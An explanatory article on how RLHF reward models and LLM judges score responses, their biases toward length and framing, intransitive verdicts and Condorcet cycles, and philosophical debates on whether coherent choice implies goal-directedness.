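# Reward-model biases toward length, style and framing, and whether transitive scoring makes choices coherent

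## How reward models score responses and how the scores are used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a user's prompt and a language model's response and returns one number meant to measure the response's quality. AI developers build reward models because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as tact in a condolence letter, has no correct answer that a program can check against. People can compare two such letters and pick the one they prefer, and a reward model trained on many of these choices can score responses that nobody has compared. Training a language model on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

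The scores also respond to things other than quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a standard benchmark, and found that a response's length, confident tone and agreement with the user still shifted its score.

### Comparing pairs of responses

Reward models are trained on preference data. Usually, a paid annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks which one is better, often on a scale. Lambert gives a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used eight points so that there was no middle option for a tie. Before training, developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale. Annotators can also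 rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

A label in such a dataset only ranks one response above another, and both may be wrong. For some tasks, developers can build the pairs so that the label identifies the correct response, for instance by matching a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, but an ordinary preference label doesn't guarantee that the winning response is correct.

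A language model can take the annotator's place. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine comparison less than a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that machine data is less noisy than human data but more biased. A machine's mistakes therefore tend to go in the same direction, and a reward model can learn to treat them as signs of quality.

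### Fitting a score to the comparisons

To make a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. At first the number is meaningless. Training adjusts it until the scores predict the annotators' picks, and for that one needs an assumption about how scores and picks relate. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons:

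P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the first response scores 2.0 and the second 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that an annotator picks the first response about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

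For each recorded pair, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In the example, this loss is about 0.31 if the annotator picked the first response and about 1.31 if they picked the second. A pick that the current scores make unlikely produces a larger loss and changes the scores more. Over many thousands of pairs, these changes partly cancel, and the scores settle where they best fit the whole collection. Developers usually go through the data only once because further passes tend to overfit.

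The Bradley-Terry model scores all the responses to a prompt on a single scale and treats disagreement among annotators as random variation around those scores. Real preferences may not fit this model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when they don't, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developers sampled for comparison. Two teams could consult the same people about different pools of responses and end up with different scores for the same text.

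### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

In ordinary preference data both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the formula only ever uses differences between scores for one prompt. Take any amount C(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every score for that prompt:

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 predict the same 73% as scores of 2.0 and 1.0, so the two versions can't be distinguished however many comparisons are collected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. If a poem scores 2.0 and an answer to a tax question scores 1.0, the comparisons used to train the reward model therefore give no reason to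 think that the poem is better.

This problem arises whenever researchers want to combine scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to use the median score of several reward models, which means little if each model has its own C(x), so they added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead subtracted the score of a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that", and the corrected score measures how much a response improves on it.

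### Choosing the best of several responses

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the response with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system returns the first. Only the order of the scores matters, so the unknown constant doesn't affect the choice. The method doesn't change the language model, but it requires generating N responses instead of one. Related techniques often run in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products.

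The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can do harm in rejection sampling, where developers train the language model further on the selected responses. They may keep the best response to each prompt, or pool all prompts and keep the highest scores overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses each, from which five responses are kept. Pooling takes two responses from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6. But adding 0.5 to all four of the fifth prompt's scores would not change the fit to any comparison, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. The fifth prompt would then take at least three of the five places. Pooling therefore selects responses partly on arbitrary differences between prompts' scores.

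### Training on the scores

Reinforcement learning builds the scores into the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

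average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the model before this training. The number β sets how heavily this distance is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy could drift away from such text. The policy might also come to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

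The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.0, this policy makes the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt again has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it.

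Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N selection, depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as on their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies. Wang and colleagues give an example of a misleading gap. One response beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly care which one they got, yet training with β = 1 makes the second ten times as likely relative to the first. The Bradley-Terry formula fits scores to the chance of winning a comparison, and a high chance of winning can come from a small advantage that nearly everyone notices.

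### Language models as judges

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge instead of a separate reward model. This LLM judge receives written instructions, the prompt and usually two responses, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In MT-Bench, a well-known chatbot test, the judge is instructed to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Lambert reports that LLM judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests of reward modelling, but they are easy to set up and are the main method for evaluating chatbots.

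*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes reward models from pairwise judges. A reward model maps a prompt and one response to a number, while a pairwise judge maps a prompt and two responses to a choice. Because the reward model scores each response separately, a response's score doesn't depend on what it is compared with. A judge's choice may depend on the pairing, so it could pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

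Judges do produce such circles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the criterion was coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples of summaries formed a circle, depending on the judge. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even these low rates left between a third and a half of the documents with at least one circle. All four judges are much weaker than the strongest current models, so the rates may not apply to those models.

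A judge can also grade responses one at a time, say from 1 to 5, which gives each response a numerical score, as a reward model does. These grades may not match the judge's own pairwise choices. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the two conflicted for 23% of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Some of these conflicts occur because the scale is coarse, so two responses of different quality can both receive a 4.

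Pairwise verdicts can also be turned into scores. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a judge compare each pair twice with the order swapped, keeps only the verdicts that are the same both times, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the wins and losses. The model gives each option a single number, so the scores are transitive even if the verdicts were cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

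### Where the consistency comes from

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so repeated requests can produce responses that contradict one another. Fein and colleagues used this to build a test set. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution from the attempts. The N responses in best-of-N selection may contradict one another in the same way, so any consistency in the final choices comes from the scorer.

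Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other is longer, has bold text, and attributes the colour to an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that the false answer would be preferred about 50.4% of the time. Best-of-N selection ignores the size of the gap, so given these two answers it would always return the false one.

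Another reward model might rank the same responses differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of reward models on the same preference data, starting from language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons similar to their training data. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Each model ranked the 16 responses transitively, so transitive scoring did not make the models agree.

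## What a single score guarantees

A reward model's rankings are transitive even before training, because the model ranks responses by a number. Fix a prompt, write r(A) for the score of response A, and say that A ranks at least as high as B when r(A) ≥ r(B). Then:

- Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the model ranks every pair of responses (completeness).
- If r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(B) ≥ r(C), then r(A) ≥ r(C), so the ranking is transitive.

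The top response also stays on top when others are removed. If none of ten responses scores higher than A, none in a smaller group of them does either. Economists call this contraction consistency. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) lists it with transitivity among the basic axioms that any model of utility maximization implies. A reward model can't violate it because it scores each response separately, but a judge that reads all the candidates together can, for instance by choosing B from A, B and C but A from A and B.

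A score contains no more information about order than a ranking does. One can turn any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many responses into a matching score by counting how many responses each one ranks above.

Tied scores can lead to circular choices, even though the scores are transitive. Suppose A, B and C all score 4, and the software returns whichever response comes first in the list. It then returns A from the list (A, B), B from (B, C) and C from (C, A). A tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on the list, such as alphabetical order, prevents this. Ties are common when a judge grades from 1 to 5 but rare when scores have many decimal places.

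### One prompt, one scorer, one menu

The proof assumes that a text always gets the same score. Some scorers are partly random, such as a language model that samples its reasoning before giving a grade. Suppose such a scorer always rates response B at 6 and response C at 5.5, but rates response A at 7 on one reading and 5 on another. A can then beat B when it scores 7 and lose to C when it scores 5, even though B beats C. Scoring each response once and reusing the number prevents this cycle, but the order still depends on whether A scored 7 or 5.

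The proof also assumes a single prompt. If a user rewords a question, the reward model computes new scores, which need not agree with the old ones. The model may rank A above B under one wording and B above A under the other, even though both rankings are transitive.

Best-of-N selection adds another source of variation, because each run draws a new sample of responses. Say A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 1. A run that produces B and C returns B, and a run that produces A and C returns A. The results differ even though the scorer applies the same ranking both times. Contraction consistency requires only that A win whenever it is among the candidates.

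### Rankings of texts and choices between gambles

In decision theory, coherence usually means maximizing expected utility. This involves assigning each outcome a number and choosing the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average. Besides transitivity, it requires an axiom called independence. If someone prefers gamble P to gamble Q, they must also prefer a 30% chance of P to a 30% chance of Q when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases.

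Many people who satisfy the axioms for rankings don't satisfy this one. Dohmen and Gerasimou had 308 people choose repeatedly among money lotteries. By the end of the experiment, 57.5% made choices that fitted some strict ranking of the lotteries, and 40% made choices that also fitted expected utility.

A policy gives each possible response some probability, so it is a gamble over responses. Suppose A scores 3, B scores 1 and C scores 0. A policy that always writes B averages 1, and a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5. If A's score drops to 1.5, the order of the three responses stays the same, but the mixed policy averages only 0.75, so training on average score now favours the policy that always writes B.

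Training on average reward treats the score as a utility. The comparison data give little reason to do so, because annotators only compare two definite texts. Nobody asks them whether they would accept a coin flip between texts A and C instead of getting text B for certain.

The KL penalty in the usual training objective also violates the independence axiom. Suppose the starting model writes each of two equally scored responses half the time. A policy that always writes the same one has a KL divergence of about 0.69 from the starting model, whichever response it is. A policy that writes each half the time has a divergence of zero, so the objective ranks it above both single-response policies. An expected-utility maximizer who was indifferent between the two responses would also be indifferent between either one and the mixture. Only the average-score part of the objective has the form of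 expected utility.

### Judges and majorities that run in circles

A pairwise judge doesn't give each response a single score, so it can violate transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a common chatbot test, and had a judge compare three chatbots' answers in pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, twice, and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every case. Random choices would violate transitivity 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance.

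Both judges are old, but later models also produce circles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because the LFQA-HP-1M test leaves out cases in which one answer wins the first two comparisons. Those cases can't produce a circle, so leaving them out raises the rate. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models choose between pairs of moral violations. Llama 4's choices contained a circle in seven of eight tests on the four most severe levels of violation. In the eighth, they formed a consistent ranking, but swapping the order of the two situations in each pair produced a circle.

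That result suggests that intransitivity arises partly because judges react to the order of the options. Xu and colleagues found that order explains much of the intransitivity but not all of it. Averaging over many instructions hides most of the rest. When they compared 20 chatbots by average win rate, they found no circles, but the ranking still depended on which chatbot served as the common opponent. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

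Removing the circles doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. Gupta and Kumar, whose judges compared summaries, also removed every circle by reversing as few verdicts as possible. For one judge, the resulting ranking agreed better with human ratings of coherence than a simple count of wins did. For another it agreed worse, and for the other two equally well. For Mistral-Small, agreement was 0.071 both before and after the reversals, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so its final ranking was transitive but almost unrelated to the human ratings.

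A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when each member's preferences are consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the standard example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no reward model can agree with all three majorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, some reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

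The frequency of cycles depends on how much people disagree. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. They also prove that with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random and that no response is more popular than another by more than a fixed factor. The limit on popularity is a strong assumption, because real samples often contain responses that nearly everyone rejects. A cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if the system only needs the best one. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them by 51% to 53%, so the fourth is still the obvious choice. Under the proof's assumptions, though, a response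 that beats all the others becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows.

### What a single score does to a cycle

If annotators' majority preferences form a cycle, training a reward model still produces a transitive score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response, given unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly and a model that can assign any number to any response. In the three-response Condorcet paradox, each response beats one rival with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. All three average 1/2, so they get the same score, and the reward model predicts an even split for every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that annotators had no view, even though two thirds of them agreed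 on each comparison.

If the developers collect more comparisons of some pairs than of others, the tie breaks arbitrarily. Suppose they collect twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. This ranks A above C and C above B, although a two-thirds majority prefers the opposite in both cases. The ranking agrees with the majority only on A and B, the pair the developers happened to sample most.

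A reward model's ranking can differ from the majority's even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins both of its comparisons by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 0.6. B loses to A by the same margin but always beats C, so its average is 0.7, and the reward model ranks B first. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training adopts this voting rule even when the designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

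Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices slightly improves the advice for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. If people could report utilities instead, fitting a score to those reports by least squares would recover the average utility, which accounts for how much the poorer students lose.

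Some preference models don't use a single score, so that they can represent cycles. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), gives each response a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a preference from each pair of vectors. In two dimensions, the calculation can be as simple as the sine of the angle from one vector to the other. If responses A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the sine for each comparison is about 0.87, which the logistic function converts to a 70% probability. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 70% probability. Any single score would get at least one of these three comparisons wrong.

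This flexibility makes it harder to represent a response that is better than all the rest. To beat A, B and C, a fourth vector would need all three to lie in the half-circle it beats, but three vectors spaced evenly around a circle never fit into half of it. More dimensions help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which no response can beat all the members. Their model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a high enough score can outweigh any cycle. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this improved accuracy by 1.23% with a small base model. This modest gain suggests that cycles are a minor part of what the test measures.

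A system that allows cyclic preferences still has to return a response. Nash learning from human feedback does this by looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the Condorcet paradox, that policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Liu and colleagues show that the method settles on a single response only when one response beats every other, whereas a policy fully optimized against a reward model tends to collapse onto one response whether or not one does.

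### The money pump and the word counter

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they cost money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), an overview written mainly by Katja Grace, gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Holding an apple, they pay a small sum to swap it for a quince, then pay to swap the quince for a pear, then pay to swap the pear for an apple. They now have the apple they started with and less money. A trader can repeat this until the money runs out, which is why philosophers call it a money pump.

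Suppose an automated editing program keeps a current draft, generates alternatives, and replaces the draft whenever a judge prefers an alternative. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the program can go from A to C to B and back to A, using computation at each step. If the judge instead compares fixed scores, one per draft, every replacement must raise the score, so the program never returns to a draft it has replaced.

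But a scorer that only counts words passes the same test, even though it ranks a 900-word essay above "Paris" as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" A circle of swaps would have to raise the word count at every step and still end at the count where it began, which is impossible. The word counter's ranking is complete and transitive, and its choices are contraction consistent. If it ranks policies by their average word count, it also satisfies independence, which makes it a full expected-utility maximizer.

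The money-pump test measures losses only by the chooser's own preferences, so it misses the burden on the reader, who has to get through the essay. The word counter passes because it never gives up words for nothing. Passing is therefore no reason to think that a reward model scores quality.

### Shah's argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general argument that coherence alone says little about a system. Shah's target was a line of reasoning about superintelligent AI: such a system would be rational, a rational system maximizes expected utility, and therefore the system would pursue goals and be dangerous. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out the objection before replying to it. In steps, it runs:

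1. Describe a system by what it does after every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far.
2. Define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the system does what this description says and 0 whenever it does anything else.
3. The system always gets 1, which is the maximum, so it maximizes expected utility under this function.
4. The same construction works for every system, so the fact that a system maximizes some utility function rules out no behaviour.
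5. Some behaviour isn't goal-directed. A robot that merely twitches is an example.
6. Therefore, the fact that a system maximizes some utility function doesn't show that it pursues goals.

The argument relies on letting utility depend on whole histories. Grace's example is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but nobody would call this a money pump, because the traveller wanted the trip. If any difference between histories can count in this way, as the next section discusses, no sequence of choices has to be a mistake.

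Grace accepts that the construction is possible but thinks it proves less than it seems to. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out, and whether a system is coherent depends on its actual preferences as well as its behaviour. Grace describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the program actually prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Grace calls this a force toward coherence and guesses that it also tends to make systems more goal-directed, because a system that stops working against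 itself makes more progress toward its goals.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under Grace's essay that nobody can yet say what preferences inside a real system are. Ngo compared utility to a character's health points in a computer game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Shah replied that the disagreement was narrower than it looked. Shah accepted that coherence may well give a system that already has goals a reason to pursue them more consistently, but argued that intelligence and the axioms of rationality don't by themselves show that a system has any goals. Grace largely agreed.

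Others reply to Shah that the claim that a system maximizes utility is less empty if we know what the system would do in situations that never arose. A single history fits countless utility functions, but a full record of choices from the same options in different situations fits far fewer. This reply works only if there is also a limit on what utility may depend on. Step 1 already covers every possible history, so if utility may depend on the history and the action, the construction fits even a complete record. If utility may depend only on, say, how much food an animal ends up with, the claim that the animal maximizes it can be false.

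Another reply is that training should remove a strange preference for running in circles, because in an environment that rewards results, a system that runs in circles earns less reward than one that doesn't. This is plausible for many AI systems, but it adds a premise about how people build them, and Shah argued that coherence isn't enough without such a premise.

### Which replies apply to a reward model

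The force toward coherence that Grace describes has little effect on a reward model. AI Impacts lists conditions under which a system would become more coherent by itself: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it to change, and it can alter its own preferences. A reward model in use is a fixed function that meets none of these conditions, and its ranking for each prompt contains no cycles to remove. Its developers can change it, but AI Impacts points out that outsiders with such power mainly want the system's preferences to match their own. Developers who found that their reward model favored longer responses would retrain it because they disliked that preference.

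Ngo's objection is also less of a problem for a reward model than for an agent. A reward model outputs its scores directly, so nobody has to infer its ranking from a long record of actions.

The reply about unobserved situations applies best to reward models, because researchers can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no language model would write. They can take a response, lengthen it without adding information, and see whether the score rises. Because the inputs are texts, they don't need to invent a utility function over histories to explain the result. A test can therefore refute the claim that a given reward model scores accuracy and ignores length. Such tests always rely on a sample, because there are too many possible texts to score them all.

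Training removes some strange scoring functions. A reward model that scored responses by how often the letter q appears would predict annotators' picks badly, so training would move it away from that rule. But if the longer response won more often in the training data, a model that gives some weight to length predicts those picks better than one that ignores it, and training will keep the preference for length.

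## When two responses count as the same option

A reward model that favours length can rank a long version of an answer far above a short version that makes the same points. This is consistent as a ranking of texts, and looks inconsistent only if the two versions count as one answer. The axioms of consistency include no rule for deciding when two options are the same. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to decide this for human choices.

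### Sen's last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes Sen's main example. A guest at dinner can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing, and politely takes nothing. If the basket held two apples, the guest would take one.

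If the apples are called 1 and 2, the guest takes nothing when the options are nothing or apple 1, but takes apple 1 when apple 2 is also available. This violates contraction consistency, because the guest chooses apple 1 from three options but rejects it when one of the others is removed. But the guest is following a rule against taking the last apple, and an observer who knows the rule sees no conflict between the two choices.

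In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the guest learns something about the host from what else is on the menu. Bossert and Suzumura point out that the guest can have ordinary transitive preferences over consequences, because tea in a house where people use cocaine is a different consequence from tea in a house that is presumably free of it.

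For the apple example, they add the norm to the theory as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. A set of choices is then rational if a single preference relation can explain every choice as the best permitted option. For the guest, the only forbidden choice is apple 1 from the menu "nothing or apple 1".

Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limits on the list, so a list that forbids everything except what the person chose will fit any choices. They say they don't endorse every norm the list could express. Someone still has to decide which norms are genuine, and can't do so from the choices. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, accepts that there are practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but maintains that any defence of them has to refer to something external.

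### Maurice and the emptiness problem

The philosopher John Broome raised the same difficulty for transitivity, using an imaginary man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't seem cowardly to him, because he regards a trip to Rome as cultured. His preferences are circular, though he can explain each of them.

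The usual way to save transitivity is to describe the options more finely, which philosophers call reindividuation. "Staying at home" becomes two options, one cowardly and one not. Maurice's ranking is then:

1. home, without cowardice
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, with cowardice

This ranking contains no circle. But the method makes too many preferences count as transitive. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) shows this with an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative and likes it when Renault is. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

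Any cycle of preferences can be removed by splitting an option according to what it is compared with. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can treat "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different options. The first then ranks above B, B above C, and C above the second, so there is no cycle. If such splitting is always allowed, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, which Broome calls the emptiness problem. Shah's argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function relies on the same freedom to redescribe options.

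The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes two ways to treat differences between options. One is to limit which differences can make two options distinct. The other is to accept that anyone's preferences can be made to fit the theory, and to use it to describe what people want instead of judging whether they are rational.

### Broome's requirement of indifference

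Broome wants limits on which differences between outcomes can matter, and offers two versions. The principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The requirement of indifference lets people draw whatever distinctions they like, but they must rank two outcomes equally if no difference between them justifies a preference. Broome's term for a difference that justifies a preference is "justifier".

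Herb is irrational under both versions. All he wants from Fiat shares is their return, which doesn't depend on the alternative on offer, so he must rank the two Fiat options equally, and his preferences are circular again. Whether Maurice is irrational depends on whether staying at home really would be cowardly. If it would, one way of staying at home is better than the other, and he may rank them differently. If not, he is as irrational as Herb.

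This solution is a problem for followers of David Hume, who held that no preference is irrational in itself. Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who place no rational limits on preferences, from moderate ones, who think some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that the moderate position fails because, without limits on how people divide up their options, every combination is allowed. The requirement of indifference sets a limit, but only by ruling out particular preferences, such as a preference between the two Fiat options, and a Humean can't accept that.

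Filipović thinks justifiers are hard to identify. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes the evening worse in a way that counts. That is close to asking whether Maurice's preference is rational, which the justifier was supposed to explain. If the feeling counts, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred of Fiat next to Volkswagen shouldn't count too.

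### Replies to Broome

James Dreier tried to keep transitivity meaningful without deciding which differences count. Once home with cowardice and home without it are treated as separate options, Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying home cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he would stay home when doing so wasn't cowardly, his preferences are transitive, but if he would still go mountaineering, they are intransitive even under the finer description.

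Hadrien Mamou objects to this test in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). Mamou's character Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she may well prefer skiing to any kind of evening at home, so she fails the test. Dreier could give her a different test that splits Rome, rather than home, into two options. Mamou replies that people would then have to check every imaginary comparison of this sort before they could call themselves rational.

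Filipović's simpler objection is that Herb passes the test. Herb can say that he would prefer Fiat in its Renault setting to Volkswagen, and nothing in Dreier's theory prevents him from saying so, even though his choices are as circular as before.

Mamou thinks decision theory never faced the problem. Textbook exercises about bets on coloured balls list only sums of money, which assumes that the gambler doesn't care about the colours. The theory takes for granted that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the chooser. If Maurice cares about cowardice, his preferences only seemed circular because the description with three options was incomplete. If he doesn't, three options are enough and he is irrational. He can't hold that both descriptions are complete. A separate theory of representation has to settle which one is right before decision theory starts. Nobody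 has yet worked out such a theory, though, and Filipović notes that Herb cares a great deal about which shares are offered together, so a complete list of what matters to Herb would make him rational.

Filipović concludes that every solution has one of two problems. If the chooser's interests determine which differences count, nearly every difference will count, because a person who ranks A high in one pairing and low in another usually has some reason. If something else determines which differences count, the theory needs claims about what is worth caring about, and these vary by context. For example, whether it is cowardly to stay at home depends partly on local ideas of courage.

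Filipović would therefore describe options coarsely, as things a person can choose, trade and end up with regardless of the alternatives. A stolen $100 still differs from a gift of $100, because the history stays with the money. On this view, Maurice's evening at home is the same option whatever the alternative, so his preferences really are circular, and transitivity isn't a requirement in every domain.

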